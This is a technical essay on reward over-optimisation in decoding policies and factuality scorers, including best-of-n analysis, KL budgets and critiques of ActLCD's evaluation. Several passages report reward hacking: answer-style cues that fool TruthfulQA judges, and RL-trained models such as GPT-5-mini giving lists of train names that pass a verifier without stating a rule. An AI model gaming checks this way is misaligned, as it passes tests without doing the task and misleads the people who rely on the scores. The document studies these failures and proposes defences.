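The benchmark *TruthfulQA* (2021) shows how much information wording can carry. Its automatic judge, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human verdicts, agreed with people on 90–96% of answers from models it had not seen in training. The judge is accurate enough for many comparisons, but using it as a reward is riskier because training can make the answers it misjudges more common.

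Many researchers use a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA instead. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) and Mark Kurzeja showed that two simple tricks could answer much of it. The first is to rule out any option that implies another, since only one can be correct. For example, "Jesus turned water into wine" can be ruled out because, if it were right, "water can be turned into wine" would be right too. The second is to pick the option that differs most from the rest. On 256 questions, the tricks together would in theory reach 79.6% accuracy, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. A program that used a language model to apply them got about two thirds right without seeing the questions.

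*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* explains that the benchmark's creators wrote many of the options as paraphrases to help with marking free-form answers. Originally, a program compared the probabilities that a model gave to each option separately. Tricks that rely on comparing the options became a problem when people started showing models all the options at once. The new version has only two options per question.

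The two-option version still contains clues to which answer is true. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of each answer, including its length, how much it hedges and whether it opens with a negation. The classifier told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time without seeing the questions. Negation was the most useful clue, because 25% of the true answers open with one, compared with 6% of the false ones. True answers often start with "No" because many of the questions are about popular misconceptions.

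A judge trained on these answers could learn to reward "No" instead of the truth. The same work offers evidence of this from tests of classifiers on 131 new questions whose false answers were written in the style of true ones. A classifier based on a three-billion-parameter Llama model scored 26.7% after training on the original answers, far worse than guessing, and 45.0% after training on 476 pairs chosen to remove most of the clues. Accuracy rose significantly for five of the nine types of classifier. The new questions were designed to mislead, so these figures exaggerate how often a judge would fail on ordinary text. However, a policy in training also pushes text towards whatever the judge gets wrong.

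A designer can test whether style affects a judge's scores before using it. One way is to rewrite each answer in a set in several styles without changing its facts, for example with and without an opening "No". If the scores change with the style, training can exploit the difference.

### Exact checks can be gamed too

A program that checks a final answer doesn't score its wording, but it may accept answers that miss the point of the task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that explained the direction, such as "trains with a red car go east". The usual verifier checks only whether the rule gives the right direction for every train in the examples, so a list such as "train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east" passes although it contains no rule.

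The researchers detected such lists by checking each answer again with the trains renamed. A rule about red cars still passes this check, but a list of the old names fails. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Olmo 3, which were all trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, sometimes gave lists. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. There were 458 lists in the harder half of the difficulty levels and 40 in the easier half. GPT-5-mini gave none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

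Comparing existing models can't isolate the cause, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model, changing only the verifier. With the usual check as the reward, the gap between the two scores appeared partway through training and kept growing, but it stayed near zero with the renaming check. These results all come from one kind of logic puzzle, and the researchers leave open how far they apply elsewhere.

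### What a decoding policy can reach

The frozen model limits what a decoding policy can produce, but some of these routes need very little.

A decoding policy can influence when an answer ends. Suppose that after each sentence the model stops with probability 0.3 and continues with probability 0.7. Its answers average 3.3 sentences. Raising the temperature at those points to 1.25, the highest that Su and colleagues' per-token policy could choose, raises the probability of stopping to 0.34 and shortens the average answer only slightly, to 3.0 sentences. But if stopping is even slightly more probable than continuing, greedy decoding always ends the answer after one sentence.

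Low temperatures can also make a model with a mild preference for safe wording use it almost every time. If the model at temperature 1 opens each sentence with a vague phrase 60% of the time, independently of the others, all ten sentences of an answer will be vague in about 0.6% of samples. With greedy decoding, all ten will be vague every time if the vague phrase is always the most probable.

A decoding policy can also game the reward through repetition, because layer contrasting sometimes makes a model repeat itself. If the repeated claims are true, a precision reward that doesn't filter out duplicates could favour the settings that cause the repetition.

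Choosing among several complete answers gives a policy the most room to game the reward. If the model refuses a question 5% of the time, the chance of at least one refusal is 56% in 16 independent samples and 96% in 64. A program that keeps the sample with the highest all-or-nothing score could then pick the refusal whenever the other samples contain errors. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that a reward model's accuracy on labelled examples may not match its performance when a program uses it to select among samples. They also note that reinforcement learning can lead to severe gaming of reward models that score each step, which matters for anyone who wants to give a per-token policy more frequent rewards.

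A policy that only changes the temperature probably cannot game the reward in other ways. Jiang and colleagues had to fine-tune their models to write biographies full of trivial claims. If a frozen model has a 2% chance of writing a trivial sentence at any point, the probability of ten in a row is about 10⁻¹⁷, and no temperature can make an option with a 2% chance the most likely one. A policy is also unlikely to steer an answer about a lawyer towards immigration law unless the model already tends to move towards that topic. But a frozen model may have learned to game rewards in its own earlier training. GPT-5-mini already produces lists in place of rules, so a policy rewarded by the same kind of check could favour settings that make such lists more common.

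It is still unknown whether a decoding policy has gamed a factuality reward. None of the experiments described here tested this, because the researchers either changed the model's weights or studied the scorer. The closest evidence concerns a fixed decoding rule. When Tian and colleagues applied DoLa to a model that answered medical questions, it did not both increase the number of correct claims and reduce the number of incorrect ones. Decoding can therefore improve one count while worsening the other, and training a policy on precision alone would not reward it for keeping the number of correct claims high.

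## How far to optimise an imperfect reward

A flaw in a reward does little harm while the text that exploits it is rare. Optimisation makes such text more common, so the harm depends on both the flaw and the strength of optimisation. Up to a point, stronger optimisation usually also improves the quality the reward is meant to measure. Over-optimisation begins when the reward keeps rising but that quality has stopped improving.

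### One flawed answer in a hundred

Suppose a frozen model answers a question truthfully 60% of the time, and a factuality scorer gives those answers 0.8. Another 39% of its answers are false and score 0. The remaining 1% are also false but score 1 because of a flaw in the scorer. Best-of-n sampling, a decoding action that applies to the whole answer, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

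The program keeps a flawed answer whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability $1-0.99^n$. It keeps a true answer with probability $0.99^n-0.39^n$, the chance that no flawed answer turns up minus the chance that all $n$ answers are ordinary false ones.

| n | Flawed answer kept | True answer kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60% | 0.49 |
| 5 | 5% | 94% | 0.80 |
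| 16 | 15% | 85% | 0.83 |
| 128 | 72% | 28% | 0.94 |

The score keeps rising as n grows, but the share of true answers peaks at n = 5. From n = 51 onwards, the program does worse than it would by taking the model's first answer. Checking the scorer on ordinary text could easily miss the problem, because a sample of 50 answers has a 61% chance of containing no flawed answers.

### Distance from the model's ordinary output

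A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no n, so researchers usually measure the strength of optimisation by the KL divergence between its output distribution and the model's ordinary one. This is the same average log ratio of probabilities as in the prefix scorer's penalty, but over whole texts instead of single tokens. With natural logarithms, a text that becomes twice as likely has a log ratio of 0.69 nats.

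For best-of-n, a short calculation gives a standard figure. Rank the model's ordinary outputs by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The rank $u$ of the best of n samples has density $nu^{n-1}$, compared with a density of 1 for an ordinary output. The average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$ over that density is

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and 3.86 at n = 128. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. The bound is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice in n samples. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. In the example with flawed answers, the true divergence at n = 128 is 2.88 nats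 if the program breaks ties at random.

### Measured curves

Measuring over-optimisation directly would take a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with six billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the response it scored higher in each pair was always marked as preferred. The researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with between three million and three billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and recorded the gold score.

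With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α sets the early gain and β the later decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

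Random scoring errors alone would not make the gold score decline. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, the gold score rises by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score. The gold score falls only if errors are worse among high-scoring outputs, as with the 1% of flawed answers. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to text unlike the proxy's training data.

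Larger proxies and more training data led to better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The curves show only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. If the gold model's scores don't reflect what people want, real quality could start to decline earlier than the curves suggest.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality from over-optimisation.

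Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If the target scores of ordinary outputs are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A budget of 2 nats therefore allows a gain of at most two standard deviations. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the predicted gain by only about 41%. They recommend a KL budget that grows in line with log(pM).

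In their experiments, the peak gold score closely followed the square root of log $M$, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels had no noise. With noisy labels, R² was 0.95 to 0.96, and log $M$ fitted just as well as its square root for the smallest proxy. The researchers increased $M$ by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the gains may come as much from more varied prompts as from more labels.

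The theory of Aouad and colleagues also suggests why optimising against real proxies causes a decline. They show what gain is achievable by using an ideal proxy, which scores each output by its expected target value given the data. Further optimisation against this proxy eventually stops helping, but it does no harm. Optimisation does harm only if the proxy gives high scores to outputs on which it has little data.

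### Selecting answers from a frozen model

Two studies from 2025 examine how to choose among a model's answers without changing its weights. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) looked for the setting at which the target peaks, which they call the hacking threshold. Their main theorem is that as n grows, the average target either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. They title the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows for a target that improves indefinitely.

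The theorem is too broad because it covers any target that is bounded and never negative. Suppose that, in order of score, the bottom 50% of a model's answers are false, the next 40% true, the next 9.9% false and the top 0.1% true. The share of true answers is then 40% at n = 1, 61% at n = 3, 5% at n = 45 and 63% at n = 1,000, so the curve turns twice. The conclusion does hold if quality rises with the score and then falls without rising again. A designer should therefore plot the whole curve instead of stopping at the first turning point.

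Soft best-of-n can be tuned to avoid the decline. The program draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s}$, where $s$ is the answer's score. At λ = 0 every answer has an equal chance, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. The best λ is the one at which score and target are uncorrelated among the answers the program picks. Below that value, higher-scoring picks are still better on average, so raising λ helps, while above it they are worse on average, so raising λ further does harm.

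Because soft best-of-n has two settings, n and λ, Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which has only one. It draws the number of answers to generate from a Poisson distribution and keeps the answer with the highest score. The HedgeTune algorithm finds the best setting for ordinary best-of-n, soft best-of-n or Best-of-Poisson, but it needs a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. In a test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, the researchers made the proxy disagree with the target only for the top 5%. From n ≈ 50, soft selection with the tuned λ achieved a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained proxies with 44 million parameters on preferences from a larger reward model, and the tuned methods again avoided the decline. Both experiments used reward models as the target, not human judgements of truth.

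Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how much of the possible improvement an imperfect scorer can deliver. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the loss relative to a better policy is

$$\frac{C}{n}+\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$$

The coverage coefficient $C$ measures how rare the better policy's answers are in the frozen model's output. If that policy gives only correct answers, and 5% of the model's answers are correct, $C$ is 20. The first term shrinks with more samples, because a good answer is more likely to appear among them. In the second term, $\varepsilon^2$ is the scorer's mean squared error on ordinary outputs. Best-of-n can make an output up to n times as likely, so it can magnify rare errors. If a scorer is exact except on 1% of outputs, which it scores 1 instead of 0, then $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.01 and the second term reaches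 1 at n = 100. The bound then guarantees nothing for a target between 0 and 1.

Coverage limits every selection method, and none can guarantee a loss below $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which is 0.11 when $C$ is 20 and $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.01. Best-of-n may not reach this limit even with the ideal n. If ε falls to an eighth of its value, the guaranteed loss of best-of-n falls only to about a quarter, while that of the best possible method would fall to an eighth.

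Huang and colleagues designed a method, InferenceTimePessimism, that achieves the better rate. It replaces the KL penalty with one based on chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in an output's probability more heavily. The method multiplies the ordinary probability of an answer with score $s$ by

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{s-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

In this formula, β sets how cautious the method is, and the program chooses the cut-off λ so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Answers that score below the cut-off get zero probability, and the weights of the others grow linearly with the score instead of exponentially. With these weights, drawing more samples can't push the result below a guaranteed level.

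The gains in the experiments depended on the reward model. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n with 8,192 samples lowered the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 5.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the other differences were not significant. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers chose the best β for each case but did not tune n.

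### Adding up small changes in temperature

A decoding policy that controls temperature makes many small changes instead of one large selection. The KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so small changes add up.

For the three cities in the first section's example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 gives a divergence of

$$0.867\log\frac{0.867}{0.665}+0.117\log\frac{0.117}{0.245}+0.016\log\frac{0.016}{0.090}\approx0.116$$

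If all 200 tokens of an answer were this uncertain, the total would be about 23 nats. In practice, many tokens are nearly certain. Suppose instead that 40 tokens resemble the city example and 160 have a top candidate with probability 0.99 and one alternative. For the temperatures available to Su and colleagues' per-token policy, the divergences in nats are:

| Temperature | Uncertain token | Predictable token | 200-token answer |
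|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.408 | 0.010 | 17.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.116 | 0.009 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 1.6 |

By the best-of-n formula, 6.1 nats corresponds to choosing from about 1,260 complete answers. But a fixed temperature of 0.5 is a common setting and uses no reward. The two procedures can have the same KL but exploit a faulty scorer to very different degrees. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL to compare methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for similar changes in reward, and they note that a small, well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially.

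A decoding policy can make such a change with a single action. In the earlier example, where an evasive opening has probability 0.4 and two informative ones have 0.3 each, greedy decoding at that position adds only −log 0.4 = 0.92 nats, much less than a harmless change of temperature across the whole answer would add.

Small changes can also build up in one direction. For the model that opens 60% of its sentences with a vague phrase, a temperature of 0.5 at that choice raises the share to 69%. This adds only 0.02 nats per sentence, but it roughly quadruples the chance that all ten sentences open with a vague phrase, to 2.5%.

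A small action set alone doesn't keep a policy safe. It limits the size of each change but not where the changes fall or how they add up. A policy that chooses once per prompt from six settings has much less room to search for exploits than one that chooses repeatedly, even if some settings change the text a lot. For any policy, the designer should report KL alongside the rates of refusals, vague answers and other known problems.

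The result also depends on which decoding setting serves as the reference. If users normally run the model at temperature 0.5, that setting is a more useful reference than temperature 1. Greedy decoding can't serve as the reference because it assigns zero probability to every token it wouldn't pick, which makes the divergence infinite.

### What each control costs

Every limit on optimisation reduces the improvement when the reward is right. The example with the 1% of top-scoring answers illustrates this trade-off. The table compares the case where those answers are false, as before, with the case where they are true and the scorer has no flaw to exploit. All figures except those for the single answer and best-of-5 assume unlimited samples.

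| Method | True answers if the 1% are false | True answers if the 1% are true |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 60% | 61% |
| Always keep the highest score | 0% | 100% |
| Early stopping, at best-of-5 | 94% | 99% |
| KL penalty, exponential weights with λ = 5 | 95% | 99% |
| Pessimistic linear weights with β = 0.49 | 98% | 100% |

All three controls lower the share of true answers by at most about one percentage point when the scorer is right, and they prevent a collapse when it is wrong. But these settings suit the example unusually well. The KL penalty is too strong with λ at 1, where only 76% of the answers are true, and too weak with λ at 20, where 52% are. The linear weights do best partly because ordinary false answers all score 0, which is the cut-off. In real data, the scores of true and false answers overlap, so a cut-off would also remove some true answers.

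A **KL penalty** is easy to add to training, but it penalises harmless changes along with harmful ones. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was similar to that of early stopping. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Early stopping means scoring answers from successive versions of the policy with a measure that the reward doesn't use, such as human fact-checking, and keeping the best version. This gives up little improvement if the measure is accurate. With 100 labelled answers per version, the standard error is about 2 percentage points when 94% are true, which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to find the exact peak. A single stopping point also can't suit every prompt, because some peak earlier than others.

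**Action bounds.** Setting a minimum temperature of 0.5 would limit the probability of the evasive opening in the earlier example to 47%, compared with 100% under greedy decoding. But the same minimum reduces accuracy where the model's most likely output is right. In the city example, it limits the probability of "Canberra" to 87%, also down from 100%. Bounds are therefore most useful when the designer knows which actions cause trouble and can remove them without losing much else.

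**Reward ensembles.** An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. If the lowest score is used, an answer scores highly only when every model rates it highly. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that can reduce over-optimisation. Ensembles help more when their models make different mistakes. If three scorers each overrate a separate, random 1% of answers, all three overrate only one answer in a million. If they share half of their errors because they learned from similar data, all three overrate about 0.5% of answers, and best-of-128 picks one of those 47% of the time. Using the lowest score also penalises good answers that any one model underrates. If each scorer independently underrates 10% of true answers, 27% of true answers get at least one low score. The designer also has to run three scorers instead of one.

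Pessimistic scoring lowers a score where it is uncertain, which preserves more of the improvement where the scorer is reliable. A simple version subtracts a multiple of the disagreement between several scorers. If two answers both average 0.8, but the scorers differ by 0.02 on one and 0.3 on the other, subtracting the full difference gives 0.78 and 0.5. This also lowers the scores of unusual true answers, about which the scorers are most likely to disagree. It does not penalise errors that all the scorers share, so the policy's output still needs an independent check.

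## Measuring whether the policy helps

A decoding policy helps if it gives better answers to new questions than the best fixed setting and the improvement is worth the extra time. A higher reward doesn't prove this. Neither does a higher score than greedy decoding, because one well-chosen temperature might do as well.

### A fair comparison

A convincing test has seven parts:

1. Divide the questions into training, validation and test sets before labelling anything, and keep near-copies of a question in the same set.
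2. Tune the static baseline on the validation set, over at least the range of settings open to the policy and for the same measure.
3. Run a random mix, which uses each action as often as the policy does but ignores the text.
4. Run a simple rule, such as lowering the temperature whenever entropy is below a threshold. Tune the threshold and try the opposite rule too.
5. Train the policy several times with different random seeds.
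6. Measure the time per token and the length of the answers.
7. Score the answers with a measure that played no part in the reward.

Comparing the policy with the random mix and the simple rule helps to explain a gain. Suppose the model solves 72% of the test problems with the best fixed setting, 73% with a random mix, 75% with an entropy rule and 80% with the policy. Varying the setting then adds about one point, and reacting to entropy adds about two more. The other five depend on the policy's other inputs. If the random mix had also reached 80%, the policy's choices would have added nothing.

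The policy and the baseline should answer the same questions, because comparing their answers question by question gives a more precise estimate of the gain. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, only the policy is right on 90 and only the baseline is right on 60. The gain is 3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2 points and a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 5.4. Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of questions would raise the standard error to about 2 points, and the interval would include zero.

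That interval reflects only the variation from the choice of questions, but results also vary between training runs. If five runs gain 2, 5, −1, 4 and 5 points, the average gain is 3, but its 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 6.2.

The three main studies of learned decoding policies include different parts of this test:

| Check | ActLCD | Su and colleagues | Bhardwaj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
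| Separate test questions | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Tuned static baseline | Yes | Yes | No |
| Random mix of actions | No | Yes, in equal shares | No |
| Simple uncertainty rule | Confidence rule, in one direction | Policy trained on entropy alone | No |
| Repeated runs | None reported | Three | None reported |
| Latency | Measured | Not reported | Argued to be small, not measured |
| Answer length | Counts of true claims on one benchmark | Plots | Part of the reward |
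| Scorer independent of the reward | On some benchmarks | Exact check, the same as the reward | No |

### ActLCD: gains and losses

Zhang and colleagues compared ActLCD with greedy decoding, with DoLa applied at every token, and with SLED, a related method that tracks how the logits change from layer to layer. The table shows ActLCD's gains in percentage points for five general-purpose models. Each cell lists the gain over greedy decoding first, then the gain over the best of the three alternatives.

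| Model | TruthfulQA | LongFact | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | +16.75 / +3.95 | +3.30 / +3.30 | +7.51 / +6.12 | +7.21 / +6.52 |
| GLM4 | +1.27 / +1.27 | −1.45 / −2.16 | +3.02 / +2.10 | +3.94 / +3.11 |
| Mistral | +19.81 / +5.90 | +0.17 / +0.01 | +0.35 / +0.35 | +5.83 / +5.45 |
| Gemma 2 | +15.34 / +1.61 | +1.68 / +0.36 | +2.45 / +2.32 | +1.21 / +0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +8.12 / +5.78 | +1.70 / +1.39 | +6.86 / +5.90 | +0.45 / +0.45 |
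| Average | +12.26 / +3.70 | +1.08 / +0.58 | +4.04 / +3.36 | +3.73 / +3.18 |

In Zhang and colleagues' preprint, ActLCD did better than state-of-the-art methods in most comparisons but not all, though the abstract of their EMNLP version describes it as better on five benchmarks. With GLM4, ActLCD did worse than greedy decoding on LongFact, while DoLa did better.

The preprint's headline gains are the largest it reports for any model. On TruthfulQA, the headline gain is 19.81 points, while the average across models is 12.26. For Llama, Mistral and Gemma, DoLa alone achieved between 70% and 90% of ActLCD's gain over greedy decoding. Learning when to contrast could therefore account for only 1.6 to 5.9 points for those three models.

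The TruthfulQA score multiplies the percentage of truthful answers by the percentage of informative ones, so it can differ from the percentage that are both. For Llama with ActLCD, 52.7% of the answers were truthful and 84.8% were informative, which gives a score of 44.7%, but the share that were both could be anywhere from 37.5% to 52.7%. It is probably below 44.7%, since evasive answers tend to be truthful but uninformative. Counting the answers that are both truthful and informative would measure this share directly. The two percentages can also move in opposite directions. For GLM4, truthfulness rose by 4.7 points and informativeness fell by 4.0.

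Some of the other gains are too small to interpret. The StrategyQA percentages are consistent with a test of 2,290 questions, so Mistral's gain of 0.35 points amounts to eight more correct answers. Llama gained 172, which is very unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of questions. But Zhang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so we can't tell how much the gains would change with another seed.

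The comparison was reasonably fair to the baselines. Zhang and colleagues tuned two settings of SLED on GSM8K, apparently using the test questions, since the best scores from tuning reappear in the results for four of the models. Tuning on the test questions favours SLED. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite they reported 68.99% for SLED, although another setting had reached 70.43%. ActLCD would still have been 0.38 points ahead of that higher score.

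The rule that turns contrasting on at high confidence is a weaker control. It tests only one direction, and with it Mistral scored exactly 71.00% on StrategyQA at all three thresholds, the same as with DoLa. Different thresholds should change at least a few of the 2,290 answers, so the rule may not have worked as intended for that model.

A random switch is the most important missing control. If ActLCD contrasts at, say, 30% of tokens, the control would contrast at a random 30%. DoLa sometimes lowers accuracy, so just using it less often might recover some of the loss. The preprint gives no activation rate on the test questions, so another researcher would have to measure that first.

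### Training questions in the test

The ActLCD preprint doesn't state which questions supplied the training labels and which supplied the test scores. It mentions a validation set for choosing layers, but the labelling prompts use the benchmarks' own questions and, for most of them, the reference answers.

The reported percentages give some evidence that Zhang and colleagues tested on all the questions with published answers in StrategyQA and TruthfulQA. All twenty StrategyQA scores in the main results correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 2,290, the number of StrategyQA questions with published answers. Nine of ActLCD's ten percentages for truthfulness and informativeness fit all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, if the researchers rounded some of them down. If the training labels came from these two benchmarks, some test questions were probably also training questions. Zhang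 and colleagues could have avoided this by training several policies and testing each on questions it hadn't seen, but they don't describe doing so.

Overlap between training and test questions would raise a policy's test score less than that of a model whose weights change, because the policy can't store facts such as the capital of Australia. It could still learn to recognise a question's hidden states and repeat the switching pattern that worked for that question, which would raise the test score without helping on new questions.

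GSM8K is less of a concern because it has separate training questions and the reported scores are consistent with its official test set of 1,319 questions. LongFact has 2,280 prompts, and Zhang and colleagues tested only 120 to save money, so many others were available for training. A new test of ActLCD should first split the questions into training and test sets, keeping related questions in the same set. StrategyQA, for instance, may have several questions about the same person.

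### Judges and package names

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the training data and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to judge answers on TruthfulQA and LongFact. OpenAI made both models, so they may share mistakes. If both mark the same true statement as false, a policy can score higher by avoiding it.

Unlike the TruthfulQA judge, which receives reference answers, the LongFact judge, GPT-4o-mini, is given no documents. The printed prompt includes the whole answer and a warning that the answer may contain errors, and GPT-4o-mini has to decide whether one claim from it is factual. "Precision" on LongFact is therefore the share of claims that GPT-4o-mini labels factual, and it is least able to judge obscure claims.

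StrategyQA and GSM8K give better evidence on this point because their answer keys don't depend on GPT-4o. The test on software packages also gives better evidence. A language model that recommends code sometimes invents a package name, and searching the public registries for Python and JavaScript can show whether the package exists.

Zhang and colleagues ran that test on nine models, four of them built for code. ActLCD had a lower hallucination rate than greedy decoding in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The average reduction was 3.4 percentage points for Python and 3.9 for JavaScript. The exception was GLM4 on JavaScript, where the rate rose from 9.56% with greedy decoding to 13.08% with ActLCD. DoLa's rate there was 14.51%, so turning contrasting off at some tokens helped, but not using it at all would have been better.

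A registry search can confirm that a package exists, but not that it suits the task. A policy could therefore lower the hallucination rate by recommending the same few well-known packages every time. Reporting the number of packages named per answer and the share that work for the task would show whether this is happening.

ActLCD was slower than greedy decoding on every model: it took 7% longer with DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 18% with Mistral, 38% with Llama, 58% with Gemma and 62% with GLM4. A 500-token answer from GLM4 would take about 59 seconds instead of 36. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that ActLCD adds only 3% to 5% to DoLa's time per token, but DoLa is itself slower than greedy decoding. The reward table gives credit for leaving contrasting off to save computation, but the measurements show no such saving, perhaps because the policy needs inputs from several layers at every token anyway.

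### A recall score above 100%

LongFact asks for long answers, so its score combines precision with the number of true claims. F1 at K sets a target of K true claims. If an answer has $S$ true claims and precision $P$, recall and F1 are

$$R=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right),\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Capping recall at 1 stops an answer from earning extra credit by continuing past the target, K. Zhang and colleagues set K to 128 but describe recall as the number of true claims divided by 128. With Gemma, their average recall was 100.70% under greedy decoding (about 129 true claims per answer) and 104.55% under ActLCD (about 134). Averages above 100% are possible only without a cap.

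Their F1 scores match the formula applied to the average precision and the average uncapped recall. Capping the averages at 100% changes the result for Gemma:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 as reported | F1 with averages capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 83.77% | 100.70% | 91.46% | 91.17% |
| DoLa | 83.66% | 104.13% | 92.78% | 91.10% |
| SLED | 83.73% | 98.68% | 90.59% | 90.59% |
| ActLCD | 83.98% | 104.55% | 93.14% | 91.29% |

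ActLCD's gain over greedy decoding falls from 1.68 points to 0.12. DoLa moves from well above greedy decoding to slightly below it.

The cap should apply to each answer before averaging, which could also change the results for the other models. Two answers with 200 and 56 true claims average 128, so recall computed from the average is 100%, but capping each answer first gives (1 + 0.44)/2 = 72%. Llama's average recall rose from 92.40% to 97.38% with ActLCD. If the extra claims came in answers that already had more than 128, the correct score would not count them. Recomputing it requires the claim counts for each answer.

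Even a correct F1 score can hide a reasonable trade-off between precision and recall. GLM4's score fell because its recall dropped, although its precision rose by 2.2 points. Calculations from the averages give about 115 true and 18 false claims per answer with ActLCD, compared with 123 true and 23 false with greedy decoding. Some users would prefer the shorter answer with fewer errors, and reporting the true and false counts separately lets them make that choice.

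### Choosing temperatures for mathematics and code

Su and colleagues ran the most complete comparison of the three, testing their per-prompt policy against the best fixed setting and against a random mix that gave each setting on the menu an equal chance. The results below are for ordinary prompts. With eight attempts, a problem counts as solved if at least one answer is correct.

| Model and test | Attempts | Best fixed setting | Random mix | Policy |
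|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 1 | 71.7% | 71.2% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 8 | 76.7% | 76.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 1 | 72.9% | 72.4% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 8 | 78.4% | 77.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 1 | 61.5% | 56.4% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 8 | 61.5% | 66.7% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, CodeContests | 1 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, CodeContests | 8 | 22.8% | 22.2% | 23.1% |
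| Qwen3-8B, CodeContests | 1 | 12.8% | 12.0% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, CodeContests | 8 | 23.1% | 22.2% | 27.4% |

On MATH, the gains are about one or two points for the four-billion-parameter model and less than one point for the eight-billion-parameter model. With one attempt per problem, Qwen3-4B solved 72.9% using the policy and 72.7% using TURN, an existing method for choosing a temperature automatically. On the programming problems in CodeContests, the gains range from 0.3 to 5.1 points, but the margins of error are also larger, at 2 to 3 points for each figure.

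The results for the smallest model show why the baseline has to suit the measure. Its best fixed setting solved 61.5% of problems with either one attempt or eight, which suggests that it gave the same answer every time. With eight attempts, the policy beats this baseline by 8 points and the random mix by 3. A fixed setting tuned for eight attempts would probably have beaten both baselines. On CodeContests, when some prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, the random mix also beat the best fixed setting at one attempt, by 14.8% to 14.0%, while the policy reached 19.7%.

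The per-token policy did much better, gaining 9 to 10 points over greedy decoding on MATH. It still solved about 78% of the problems without the number of remaining tokens as an input, whether or not the prompt mix included step-by-step prompts. Greedy decoding was the best of the policy's four temperatures on the validation problems, and the best fixed setting from the larger per-prompt menu reached only 71.7%, so the weaker menu doesn't explain the gain.

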